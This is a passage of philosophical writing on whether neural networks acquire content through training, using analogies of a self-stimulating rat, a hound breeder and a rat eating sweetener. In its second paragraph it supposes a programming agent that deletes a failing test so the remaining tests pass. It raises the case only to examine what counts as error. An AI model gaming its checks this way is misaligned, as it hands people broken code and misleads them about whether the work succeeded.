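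This lack isn't a serious problem for theories based on learning. Shea's rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain acquires a function that serves no biological need, and training could give a network such a function too. A more pressing worry is that engineers choose what training rewards. If a network's functions came from the engineers' intentions, its content would be derived, like that of a fuel gauge. But suppose a breeder keeps only the hounds that are best at following deer. She decides which dogs have puppies, yet a hound's following a fox counts as a mistake because of what its ancestors' noses did, not because of what she is thinking. Engineers similarly decide what to reward, but training then shapes the weights according to how the network's outputs fared.

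Needs might still determine what counts as an error. Suppose a programming agent has to make a program pass its tests, and it deletes the one that fails, so the remaining tests all pass. If training rewarded only passing tests, the agent may not have been wrong about anything, even though the program doesn't work. Similarly, when a rat eats sweetener instead of sugar, its reward signal is as large as ever. But a rat that keeps eating sweetener gets hungry, and this second signal indicates that something is wrong. An agent could have a second signal without having needs. If it also ran the program on real data and the program crashed, it could find out that passing the tests had not made the program work.
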